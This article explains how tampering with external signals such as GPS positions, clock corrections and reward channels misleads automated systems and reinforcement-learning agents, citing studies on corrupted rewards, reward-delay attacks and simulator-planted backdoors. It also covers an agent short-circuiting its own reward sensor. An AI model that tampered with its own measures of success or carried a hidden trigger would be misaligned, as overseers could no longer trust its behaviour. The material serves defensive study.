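# Tampering with the external signals that AI objectives depend on

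## What is a reference signal, and how does an objective come to depend on one?

Many automated systems have goals that refer to something outside the system, such as the time, a position, a temperature or a price. The system acts on the value that a clock, satellite receiver, thermometer or data feed reports, not on the quantity itself. An external source of such values is a reference signal when a system's objective depends on it. Tampering with a reference signal means deliberately making the reported value wrong, or briefly changing the quantity itself so that an accurate report is misleading. Both change the system's behaviour without changing its code or its goal.

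Behzadan and Munir (2018), in "The Faults in Our π*s", give a hypothetical example from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. An autonomous vehicle's reward depends on its distance from a destination, which is calculated from GPS coordinates. Anyone who can give the vehicle a false position can therefore corrupt its reward, and the vehicle may learn to navigate wrongly. The paper reports no test of this example.

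The *target quantity* in the example is the fact the designer cares about, the real distance still to go. The *reading* is the value the system receives for that distance. The *objective* is what the system is supposed to achieve, and here that means making the reported distance small, because the reading is the reward formula's only information about the road. Normally the reading and the real distance differ very little. GPS places a receiver to within 4.9 metres, according to NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?* (2025).

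Let p be the vehicle's true position and g its destination, and suppose a tamperer shifts every position report by the same offset d, so that the reading is p + d. The reward is highest when the reading equals g, which happens when the vehicle is at g − d. With an offset of two kilometres, the best possible policy parks two kilometres from the destination and receives the maximum reward. The fault can't be detected from the reading alone, and a more capable learner only finds the wrong position sooner. Behzadan and Munir describe the general case with a corruption function, which can vary by situation and which converts the true reward, which the agent never receives, into the reward it observes.

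### From the source to the objective

A reading travels some way before an objective can use it. In the satellite case the satellite is the physical source and the radio path is the channel. The sensor is an antenna with electronics behind it, which digitise the incoming wave and compare it with stored copies of each satellite's code. Software turns the result into a position, the phone's operating system passes the position to an app, and the app computes a reward, checks a boundary or draws a route. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, trace most of this chain for smartphones. (GNSS, for global navigation satellite system, is the generic name; the American GPS and the European Galileo are two of them.)

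Someone can tamper at any of these stages. At the source, they can change the quantity being measured. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites traders who make real trades to move a price and lure others into buying or selling. The price reading is correct but still misleads. In the channel, a tamperer can substitute a counterfeit signal, drown out the genuine one or hold it back. At the sensor, Behzadan and Munir mention lasers that blind a vehicle's cameras. In the software, the value can be changed before it reaches the program that uses it, or later, in the stored experience from which an agent learns. Manheim classes this last kind of tampering, along with rewriting the reward function, as "goal co-option", where the opponent controls the machine the victim runs on or relies on. A tamperer in the channel needs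 no such control, so a system with perfectly secure code can still be misled by a false reading.

Processing the signal gradually removes evidence of tampering. Argo and colleagues point out that the raw radio samples hold nearly all the information in the received signal, that the tracking stage keeps only part of it, and that the final position may offer very little. To their knowledge, no phone on the market gives apps access to the raw samples. The program that holds the objective is at the end of this chain, so it has the least evidence to work with. Its author may not know how many sources the position depends on. Many phones fetch the satellites' orbit data over a network instead of decoding it from the satellite signals, so a "satellite" position can depend on a server as well.

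For an agent built on a language model, the reading is usually text, such as a web page, a search result or the output of a tool. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that such readings are less trustworthy than those of physical sensors. (The OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act, is a model of decision-making devised for fighter pilots.) They say that the agent's observations lack authentication and integrity, and that text can claim anything, whereas physics limited what a radar could show. Text is surely easier to fake, but physics gives less protection than this contrast suggests. A forged satellite signal is a real radio wave with false content, and a satellite receiver accepts content from unverified senders much as a language model does.

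### Score, condition and planning input

The vehicle in the opening example uses its reading as a *score to maximise*, and so does a website that lists the best-rated restaurants first. The website's target quantity is how well people ate, and its reading is the average number of stars. Manheim notes that an attacker can feed such a system false reviews or discourage reviews from the customers likely to be least satisfied. In the second case, every review on the page is genuine. Even a small falsification affects a score, because a slightly higher number always counts as slightly better. A system that searches hard for high scores will also tend to find the entries that someone has inflated most.

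Other readings serve as a *condition on acting*, such as waiting until Friday or acting only inside a certain area. Google's Trusted Places feature, as Argo and colleagues describe it, lets a phone's owner switch off some or all of the phone's security while it is inside a chosen area. A thief who has the phone and can make it report that area needs no PIN. Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency*, a guide for airport operators, gives an example based on time, a remote gate that opens only at certain hours. The size of an error matters much less than whether it moves the reading across the boundary. An error of a kilometre has no effect if the true and false positions are both outside the area, while an error of ten metres can be decisive at the edge. The designer also has to choose what happens when no reading arrives, because a gate that stays shut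 locks out the fire engine and one that opens lets in anybody with a jammer.

An objective probably depends on a reference signal most often as an *input to planning*. A phone that plans a route home uses its position as the starting point of the route, not as a source of reward or a condition for acting. A false input produces a sensible plan for the wrong situation. The driver may notice that the street outside doesn't match the map, but an automated planner may have no second source of information to check against.

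One signal often serves several of these purposes. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic service providers, lists the aircraft systems that use satellite readings, including the flight management computer, the clock, the terrain warning, the weather radar and the data links to controllers. The dependence can also be hard to see. The Aviation Cyber Initiative advises airports to assume that any modern system with a computer interface depends at least on the time, until someone proves otherwise. That seems like a sound default for AI agents too, because their instructions often contain words like "today" and "latest".

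### How arrival times give both a position and a time

Satellite navigation supplies two of the most widely used target quantities, time and position, because a receiver uses precise time signals to calculate its position. Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks that, according to NIST, keep time to within three billionths of a second, and it continually broadcasts the time and its own position. The satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so a signal takes at least about 67 milliseconds to reach the ground. The receiver subtracts the time a signal was sent from the time it arrived and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Several such distances fix the receiver's position.

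The difficulty is the receiver's own clock, which is cheap and never quite right. Light covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock that is out by a thousandth of a second puts every distance out by some 300 kilometres. Receivers get round this by treating the clock error as one more unknown. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, give the equation for each satellite, which, without the corrections for the satellite's clock, the atmosphere and noise, is

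ρ = r + b

Here ρ is the measured distance, r is the true distance and b is the receiver's clock error, converted into metres. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, and the clock error is the same for every satellite, so there are four unknowns. Four satellites give the four equations needed to solve for them. The solution includes the correct time as well as the position, to better than a microsecond according to Scientific American.

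Whoever controls the arrival times therefore controls both the position and the clock. If every signal arrives late by the same amount, each ρ grows by the same number of metres and b accounts for the whole increase. The calculated position does not change, but the calculated time lags by the length of the delay. Unequal delays can move the position as well. A dedicated timing receiver has its antenna at a surveyed spot, so it only has to solve for b. It can do this with one satellite, which means a single false arrival time is enough to make b wrong.

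A stranger can produce such signals because civil satellite navigation is open by design. Galan-Figueras and colleagues describe the older civil signals' data, and the codes receivers use to measure distance, as largely predictable, so a forger can generate a convincing copy. The real signals are also very weak on arrival, typically well below the receiver's thermal noise. In *GPS Interference*, the summary of a briefing by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Christina Clausnitzer adds that most devices accept whatever they receive without checking it. If a forger replaces every signal the receiver uses, the equations still have a solution that is internally consistent but false, which Argo and colleagues call full deception. When the receiver tracks a mixture of real and forged signals, the measurements are generally inconsistent, and it is hard to predict whether the receiver will compute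 a biased position, no position or, as sometimes happens, a wholly forged one.

Since July 2025, Galileo has offered an operational service that authenticates the data in its navigation messages. There is still no operational service that authenticates the signals' arrival times, which receivers use to calculate position. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) notes that most receivers do not yet support authentication.

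The standard terms for interference apply well beyond radio. *Jamming* drowns out a signal so the receiver can't read it. *Spoofing* supplies a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. *Replay* or *delay* passes on a genuine signal late, when its content is out of date. Engineers call the delayed rebroadcast of satellite signals "meaconing", and *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) describes it as the simplest way to mislead a receiver, and one that remains possible even when the signals are authenticated. By the equation above, a delay common to all the satellites shifts the receiver's computed time, so a receiver with an accurate clock and a record of its last position may detect the sudden jump. Delaying each satellite's signal separately can shift the computed position without changing the time.

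A designer can write a rule for how an objective should handle a missing reading, such as one lost to jamming, but a rule for false readings, such as those produced by spoofing, is useless until something detects that they are false. According to CANSO, aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, whereas current avionics do not automatically detect spoofing. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a spoofing signal too weak to take over a receiver still adds noise, which has an effect similar to jamming.

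### Goodhart's law and the people who tamper

The trouble with measured goals is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the measure contains noise, so selecting for high values partly selects for noise. In the extremal variant, the measure's earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds at high values. In the causal variant, the person using the measure intervenes and breaks that relationship, as when a planner builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, another party, with goals different from the designer's, causes the collapse.

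In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the adversarial case, the designer's measure is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is everything else in the measure. An opponent who knows that the designer will pick cases with a high M arranges for the cases with a high X to be ones that suit the opponent, so the designer's selection favors those cases. When M is a reading, X is the gap between the reading and the target quantity. A tamperer creates new gaps rather than exploiting existing ones, as the opponent in this model does. Manheim's follow-up paper adds this possibility under the heading of input spoofing and filtering.

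Tracking the goal more closely makes a measure less vulnerable to noise, but a measure that someone has a reason to corrupt must also resist tampering. GPS tracks position very accurately when nobody interferes with it, but tests under those conditions can't show how well it would withstand deliberate interference. Accuracy may even increase the risk of tampering, because people base more decisions on a reading they have found reliable. Under Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant cite and which is closely related to Goodhart's law, the pressure to corrupt an indicator grows as more decisions depend on it.

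That pressure can come from an outsider with no interest in the system it disturbs. CANSO attributes nearly all satellite spoofing to states that are fighting or preparing to fight, and the airliners that pick up the false signals are not the target. It can also come from someone who gains from the result. Argo and colleagues mention ride-share drivers, who could make their phones report a longer trip than they drove to collect a higher fare. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The driver and the foreign army call for different defences, because the driver holds the phone and can tamper with its sensor and software as well as the radio signal. Protecting the signal better does little to secure the other two. The agent itself can also be the tamperer, if its actions can affect the instrument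 that measures its success.

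## What does a falsified reward or observation do to a learning agent?

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes its state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Q-learning, a common method, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. A false reward therefore distorts one estimate directly, and the error then spreads to the estimates for states that lead there.

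Tampering with an agent's rewards or observations during training changes what it learns, and the damage remains after the tampering stops. If the policy is fixed after training, false observations can still change what the agent does, but false rewards have no effect because the policy acts on observations alone. Behzadan and Munir's vehicle, whose reward is based on GPS, is vulnerable at both stages. A false position during training teaches it the wrong behaviour, and a false position after training can send it the wrong way. An agent that keeps learning after its release remains exposed to both dangers.

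*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) points out that accurate and consistent feedback is easy to provide in simulation but not guaranteed in practice. A reward can be false because the agent computes it from a false observation, or because someone alters it on its way from a remote supervisor, even if the observation is correct.

### True reward, corruption function, observed reward

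The corruption function mentioned in the previous section belongs to a model by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If a state s has the true reward R(s), a number between 0 and 1, and C_s is the corruption function in that state, then

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper models this with a corruption function C, which turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged elsewhere. Random noise averages out with experience, but the sensor reads 1 every time the robot is in the shower, so more experience only makes the robot more confident that the shower gives the maximum reward. The model also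 covers software bugs, badly specified goals, and tampering, including tampering by the agent itself.

Everitt and colleagues measure the harm as *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows exactly which world it is in. They prove in their "no free lunch" theorem that if an agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, every policy it could follow has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

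The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world in which each true reward is one minus its original value. For example, a robot might observe a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. In one world, the shower is really worth 0 and baking is really worth 0.6. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 1 and baking 0.4, and the corruption function changes so that the robot still observes 1 and 0.6. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step whatever it does (0 + 1 in the shower, 0.6 + 0.4 for baking), so any behavior that earns more in one world earns correspondingly less in the other.

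The factor of one half comes from adding the agent's regrets in the two worlds. Over t steps, let M be the most true reward that any policy could collect in the first world, m the least, and G what the agent actually collects. Its regret there is M − G. In the mirror world, the best policy collects t − m and the agent collects t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m, which is the largest regret possible in either world.

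Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any link between the observed and the true reward. A more intelligent agent does no better, because the missing information isn't in its data. Any defence of a reward must therefore rest on an assumption about what the tamperer can't reach, and identifying that assumption helps in judging the defence.

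### Which extra information helps

Having few corrupt states does not guarantee that an agent will learn to act well. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely and high rewards are plentiful. An ordinary learner can still end up with almost the maximum regret, and so can a more careful one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they never get evidence that a corrupt state's high reading is false.

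One solution is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable showering is. Suppose false readings occur in at most q states. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote identifies the true reward, because at most q observations are wrong and the rest agree. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent careful human evaluations back in the laboratory, where its designers have made sure that nothing corrupts the channel.

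These conditions suit a faulty sensor better than a determined attacker. The number q counts the places where the agent gets false information, and an attacker who forges satellite signals over a whole city corrupts all of those places at once. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. This assumption fails for the GPS vehicle when its signal is forged, because a false position corrupts both the reward and the state. Everitt and colleagues list corrupted state signals among their open questions.

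For cases where no cross-checking is possible, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all the states with a high observed reward instead of always going to the highest. The paper tests this in a simulated grid of 25 squares, where one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal squares were worth 0.9 each. With one goal, ordinary Q-learning ended with an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward below 0.01, while the quantilising agents averaged a true reward of 0.05 to 0.38. With four goals, the quantilising agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold for a high reward. The method therefore depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.

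### How much falsification it takes

An adversary who wants a particular wrong policy may have to tell a fairly large lie. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study Q-learning with costs, which the agent minimises, in place of rewards. Their adversaries range from one who knows the whole system to one who knows nothing. The analysis concentrates on "stealthy" falsification, in which the same state and action always bring the same false cost. Q-learning then settles down just as it would on true costs, so smooth convergence is no sign that the costs are genuine. The error in what it learns has a limit:

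largest error in the learned values ≤ largest error in the costs ÷ (1 − β)

The discount factor β is the weight given to a cost one step later. An error repeated at every step is multiplied by 1 + β + β² + …, which equals 1/(1 − β). The learned values can therefore be wrong by up to five times the error in the costs when β is 0.8, and by up to a hundred times when β is 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for an agent that plans far ahead.

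From this limit Huang and Zhu derive a "robust region", a range of falsified costs within which the adversary can't make the agent learn the policy it wants. As an example, they calculate this range for a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and one valve. The adversary wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full, so that it overflows. With true costs and β at 0.8, the agent learns a value of 8.71 for shutting the valve at that level and −26.61 for opening it (lower is better). To reverse the order, at least one of the two values has to be wrong by at least half the gap of 35.32, which is 17.66. Dividing that by five gives 3.53. If every false cost stays within 3.53 of the true one, the agent can't learn to let the reservoir overflow.

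The guarantee is cautious, since an adversary who could alter only the cost of shutting the valve at the full level would have to lower it by more than 35. But an adversary doesn't need access to the state where it wants the mistake. False costs at the middle level can change what the agent does at the low level, because the value of each state depends on the states that follow. Checking only the costs around the most dangerous decision would miss this kind of tampering.

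How often the tampering happens matters as well as how large it is. Suppose an agent can choose between two routes, one worth 10 and the other worth 6, and someone reverses the sign of the first reward with probability p. The agent then reads +10 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, so the average reading is

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10(1 − 2p)

If a good route always earns a reward of 10 and a worse route always earns 6, but each reading of the good route's reward is falsified to −10 with probability p, the good route's average reading is 10 − 20p. This falls below 6 once p exceeds 0.2, and an agent that goes by averages then prefers the worse route. With p at 0.3, the good route appears to be worth 4, even though about 70% of its readings are correct. An agent that used the median reading would keep to the better route until p reached 0.5, but only because the genuine reward in this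 example never varies.

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) tested falsified rewards in 50 simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. The agent received a reward only when it reached a goal, and each goal was worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An adversary that knew nothing about the agent reversed the sign of the reward with probability p, which was the same for every goal. As long as p is below 0.5, the average reward for each goal stays positive and the goals keep their order. Yet in the experiments where the tampering began after the agent had learned a policy, every policy failed once p rose above 0.4.

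Runs of false rewards probably explain the difference. The agents moved their estimates one eighth of the way towards each new reading, so six reversals in a row are enough to turn an estimate of 1 negative. The agent then avoids the goal and rarely collects the genuine rewards that would correct the estimate. This also fits the finding that reversing every reward ruined the policies with fewer than 400 false rewards, while occasional reversals needed more in total. Agents that explored widely at first and gradually explored less performed almost normally when p was below 0.3, even with tampering from the start.

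### Genuine rewards at the wrong time

An adversary can also do harm without changing the value of any reward. Most reinforcement learning assumes *synchrony*, meaning that the reward an agent processes belongs to the state and action recorded with it. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on this assumption. The adversary controls the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs, and can read the learner's memory but not write to it. It can hold a reward back for a limited number of steps, release another in its place or drop one. These attacks apply the *delay* described in the previous section to rewards.

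The adversary tried either to make the agent learn a bad policy (an *untargeted* attack) or to make it take a chosen action in chosen states (a *targeted* attack). Sarkar and colleagues tested both attacks on agents learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout with deep Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network. In the targeted attack, the adversary tried to make the agent stay still in states where a well-trained agent would move.

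With delays of at most eight steps, the untargeted attacks left agents with final scores near zero in Breakout and near −21 in Pong, where −21 means losing every point of a game. Doubling the maximum delay made the agents only slightly worse. Agents that had already learned to play well lost their skill when training continued under attack. Releasing stored rewards at random, or delaying all of them by the same eight steps, did about as much damage as the attack Sarkar and colleagues designed. Neither method uses knowledge of the learner, so an ordinary scheduling fault could presumably do similar harm.

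Targeted attacks, which try to make the agent take a chosen action, were harder. Random or fixed delays produced that action no more often than chance. The designed attacks succeeded much more often, and the one that learned its strategy improved as training went on. It seems that an attacker needs very little skill to make an agent incompetent, but has to know what the agent has learned so far to make it do something in particular.

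Sarkar and colleagues then added secure time stamps, a simple defence that exposes any reward arriving out of sequence. The adversary could still drop or delay rewards, as long as the remaining ones kept their order. Scores stayed near −20 in Pong and far below normal in Breakout. The targeted attack still beat random shifting in both games.

Keeping the order was not enough because the learner needs to know which action earned each reward, and order doesn't settle that. Suppose five actions earn 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the adversary holds every reward back by two steps. The first three rewards, 0, 0 and 1, then reach the learner with the third, fourth and fifth actions. Nothing has arrived out of order, but the learner credits the fifth action with what the third one achieved. Sarkar and colleagues suggest hardware that keeps states and rewards in step, or learning methods that depend less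 on exact timing. Comparing the time of each reward with the time of its action would address the fault directly, though such a check is only as good as the clocks behind it. (Delayed tool replies raise a related problem for language-model agents, which a later section takes up.)

### Steering a policy that has stopped learning

Once training is over, an adversary has to influence an agent through its observations. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) asked whether small changes to what an agent sees could make it pursue a different goal, not just fail at its own. They kept the policies of eight agents already trained to win at Pong fixed. They then trained a second neural network to make small changes to the game images so that the agents would hit the ball into the middle fifth of the opponent's line.

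Without interference, the agents did this about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a by-product of trying to win. With the altered images, they did it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do it. The changes were visible at the strength used in the main test, but Tretschk and colleagues judge that they would not disturb a human player. Someone who controls an agent's input can therefore make its policy serve their own objective without modifying it, so inspecting the policy for signs of modification would find nothing.

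This adversary needed a lot of access, however. It had to control the agent's stream of images, and it needed the inner workings of the agent's network to train a second network in the same game. If the owner updated the agent, the adversary would have to train again. Someone who forges a satellite signal from the roadside may have none of this access, but a planner that trusts its position reading completely is a much easier target than an image-based policy.

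### Simulated evidence and deployed systems

Most of these results come from small simulated worlds or from calculation, and none of the experiments involved a language model. The no-free-lunch theorem holds for any learner that meets its conditions, however capable, but the percentages and thresholds are specific to their setups. A failure at p = 0.4 in a grid can't be used to estimate when a delivery robot would fail, because that depends on the robot's learning rate, its rewards and how often it encounters them. The simulations also assume that the adversary has access, so they can't show how hard that access would be to obtain. A game of Pong lacks the second sensor, speed limiter or human operator that might catch the error on a real vehicle, so it also can't show whether those safeguards would work or could fail together.

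Someone may also have tampered with the simulator itself. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a malicious developer could use a simulator to plant a hidden behaviour in agents trained on it. Such an agent performs its task normally until a particular cue appears, then takes an action the developer chose. The developer neither saw nor altered the rewards, so protecting the reward channel would not have prevented the attack. In simulated control tasks, the cue produced the chosen behaviour more than 90 per cent of the time, with little or no loss of ordinary performance in most of them.

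Rathbun and colleagues also moved trained agents onto two physical robots. One had learned to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and the other to carry a ball to a table. Both completed their tasks without the cue and crashed when it was present. These were only demonstrations, and the success rates come from simulation, but they show that the effects of tampering with a simulator can carry over to real hardware. The researchers recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss things. Good results inside a suspect simulator are weak evidence of safety, because its developer decides whether the cue appears in a test.

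## What goes wrong when the clock is false?

The timing check suggested above for delayed rewards needs a correct clock. A computer keeps time by counting the cycles of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, and adding the result to a starting time it got from elsewhere. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of tampering with digital clocks, divides this process into three layers.

The hardware layer holds the crystal and a counter that records its cycles from when the machine is switched on. In the software layer, the operating system converts cycles into seconds and keeps a *local clock* of the date and time. It updates this clock at regular intervals, and if a program requests the time between updates, it adds the cycles counted since the last one. The network layer corrects the local clock against an outside source, because a crystal's frequency changes with temperature. Nasrullah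 and Anwar put the drift of cheap crystals at up to several minutes a day, which looks too high. Three minutes a day is an error of 0.2 per cent, while ordinary quartz is usually accurate to within 0.01 per cent, or about nine seconds a day.

Tampering with each layer requires a different kind of access. Someone has to be near the machine to change the crystal's frequency. Changing the local clock takes administrator rights, which let an intruder call the same function that synchronisation software uses to correct it. An intruder can falsify the correction by controlling the time server or a device on the path to it.

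### Jumps, wrong rates and added uncertainty

According to Nasrullah and Anwar, a sound clock never runs backwards, runs at a constant rate, matches the rate of a reference clock, and counts from the same starting date as the reference. They describe three kinds of attack that break these properties.

*Time travel* is a jump in the clock's time, either backward or forward. In Nasrullah and Anwar's example, a company accepts unfavourable contract terms to beat its rivals, but signs with its device's clock set back to a date before the other side added those terms. In a later dispute, it can plausibly argue that it never agreed to them. Nasrullah and Anwar count time travel as a breach of both the first and the fourth property, but a forward jump breaches only the fourth. Software that only checks that time never runs backwards will therefore accept a forward jump of any size.

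In *time warping*, a clock runs at the wrong rate. A clock that runs one per cent fast gains more than 14 minutes a day, although no two consecutive readings look suspicious. Nasrullah and Anwar imagine an insider at a factory who heats a control unit's timing crystal, which makes the machinery unstable and leaves no digital trace.

*Increased uncertainty* leaves the clock roughly right over the long term but makes each reading less reliable. Some databases, including Google's Spanner, wait out the uncertainty in their clocks so that they never record two changes in the wrong order. If someone raises that uncertainty from a millisecond to a second, the waits grow a thousandfold. A database that doesn't wait may get the order wrong.

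Nasrullah and Anwar worked out these scenarios only on paper. They cite an experiment in which Malhotra and colleagues kept a computer's clock stuck at a single moment by replaying old messages from a time server.

### Why a late time signal is a false one

Delaying a time signal can mislead the receiver even when the signal is authenticated. A signature shows who wrote a message and that its content is intact, but a message giving the time as noon is wrong if it arrives later.

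Computers allow for ordinary delay by measuring it. In the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the internet's standard method, a computer (the client) records when its request leaves (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4). The server records when the request arrives (T2) and when its reply leaves (T3). Huppert, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *BigTime*, give the formula for the correction that the client then makes:

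correction = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) ÷ 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. If the request takes a seconds and the reply takes b, the correction is wrong by (a − b)/2. Someone who holds the reply back for two seconds sets the client's clock one second slow, even though all four time stamps are genuine. The error can't exceed half the total travel time. The client can calculate that time from the same four values, so it can limit the error by rejecting slow exchanges. Satellite navigation has no return message, and a delay common to all the satellites makes the receiver's clock wrong by the full amount, as the first section explained.

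Even without tampering, uneven delays make time sent over the internet uncertain by about a millisecond, according to *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (Sherman, 2025), a notice from the US standards institute NIST. Tampering that shifts the time by no more than that is hard to distinguish from ordinary delays.

An automated rule can give wrong results when its readings arrive late, even if its clocks are right. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (December 2025) disclosed about 2,650 false camera activations since 2021 on English roads with variable speed limits. The cameras lagged behind the signs by around ten seconds, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. A driver could pass a sign showing 60 mph while the camera still applied the earlier,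 lower limit. The case involved no tampering and no AI agent, but an agent that acts on a stored copy of a changing rule could make the same mistake.

### The airliner whose clocks jumped ahead

Pearson's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (Reuters, August 2024) describes the best-known case of a falsified clock, in which an airliner's onboard clocks suddenly went forward by years. The aircraft lost access to its encrypted communications and stayed on the ground for weeks while engineers reset its systems. The account came from Ken Munro, founder of the British security firm Pen Test Partners, who would not name the airline or the aircraft.

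Pen Test Partners published its own account, *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety*, in January 2025. It reports that the passenger Wi-Fi was among the first systems to fail and that the aircraft was out of service for two weeks. But according to the abstract of Munro's conference talk, reproduced in TheTVDB's *GPS spoofing*, all electronic communications failed and the grounding lasted several weeks. All three versions come from the same firm, so they do not corroborate one another.

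Part of the firm's explanation can't be right as written. A digital certificate, which lets one computer verify the identity of another, carries a start date and an end date, as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Validity Period* explains. Software accepts the certificate only if its own clock shows a time between the two. If a certificate runs from 2024 to 2026 and the clock jumps to 2030, the certificate looks expired. Pen Test Partners' article instead describes certificates that were "not even valid yet", which happens when a clock is too early. This problem is common enough with new certificates that one software library backdates their start by five minutes to allow for slow clocks, according to HexDocs' *X509.Certificate.Validity*.

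The most likely explanation is a mistake in the article, since the abstract of the talk states only that the certificates became "invalid". If the article is correct, the clock must have gone backwards, which would contradict the rest of the story. Communications could have failed in either case.

The firm's explanation of the long repair is more convincing. Many GPS receivers block backward changes to their clocks but allow forward ones, for example to add a leap second (though a one-second change hardly justifies accepting a jump of years). Once the false signal had gone, the receivers treated the correct time as a rollback and kept the false time. Engineers had to reinstall the software on several systems.

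OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which draws on 950 participants from across aviation, gives evidence that incidents like this happen but does not confirm this one. Participants had seen aircraft clocks change to dates in the past or well into the future, and the report says that repairing a disabled receiver takes days or weeks. The workgroup found no targeted attack on a civilian aircraft, so the airliner probably picked up a signal meant for something else.

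OPSGROUP also compares two systems that carry text messages between pilots and controllers. In one, the ground station rejects messages with time stamps that look too old or lie in the future, so a false clock can cut the connection. The other doesn't compare the aircraft's clock with the ground station's, so messages still get through. But it can mark new messages as late when the aircraft's clock is wrong, which makes its warning about late messages useless.

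A false time can also do harm after the clock looks right again. GPS receivers store data on the satellites' orbits and replace it when newer data arrives. If forged orbit data carries a time stamp an hour ahead, the genuine data looks older, and the receiver keeps the forged data until the real time catches up. An aircraft's GPS position may look normal at first and then become less accurate as the affected satellites rise above the horizon. OPSGROUP calls this scenario plausible and cites a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, whose erratic recorded track would fit it.

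None of these aircraft systems was an AI agent. But agents reach many of their tools over connections that depend on certificates, so a false clock could cut an agent off from those tools, including any that might have shown it the correct time.

### How exposed is internet time?

Most computers correct their clocks over the internet, and the default software on many of them has little protection against a false correction. Konjerla, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Are NTP clients always right?*, tested eight programs that set a computer's clock, including the defaults in macOS, Windows Server and Ubuntu Linux. They first let each program obtain the correct time, then had all three of its time servers give the same false time, which was wrong by between 15 minutes and two years.

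The default programs in macOS and Ubuntu accepted every false time. A jump of two years took two hours on macOS and 13 minutes on Ubuntu. Windows accepted a shift of 15 minutes but refused shifts of a month or more. In a further test, it accepted a one-week shift after 36 hours. Microsoft's documentation gives a limit of two weeks for a single change, but Konjerla and colleagues warn that repeated smaller shifts might get around this limit.

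The other five programs, which implement the full protocol, kept the correct time throughout, although one crashed when the false time exceeded its limit. Comparing servers could not have exposed the error, because all three gave the same time. A rule in the full protocol against changing the clock by more than 1,000 seconds probably stopped the larger jumps. The rule is not a complete defence. Konjerla and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Mahlous intercepted the traffic of four of these programs and shifted their clocks by multiples of 1,000 seconds.

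Apple told the researchers that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Ubuntu was already due to switch to one of the more resistant programs in October 2025, with authenticated time enabled by default (a later section covers what authentication can prove).

In these experiments, the computers were already connected to false servers. How hard it is for an attacker to arrange this depends partly on who runs the genuine servers. Huppert and colleagues, who updated their measurements in June 2026, count at least 6.6 billion Apple, Microsoft and Google devices that use their maker's time service by default. Microsoft's service gave half of some 9,000 test locations the address of only one server, which leaves a computer with no second server to check it against. Three of Microsoft's servers were wrong by up to 50 milliseconds for several hours during one measurement.

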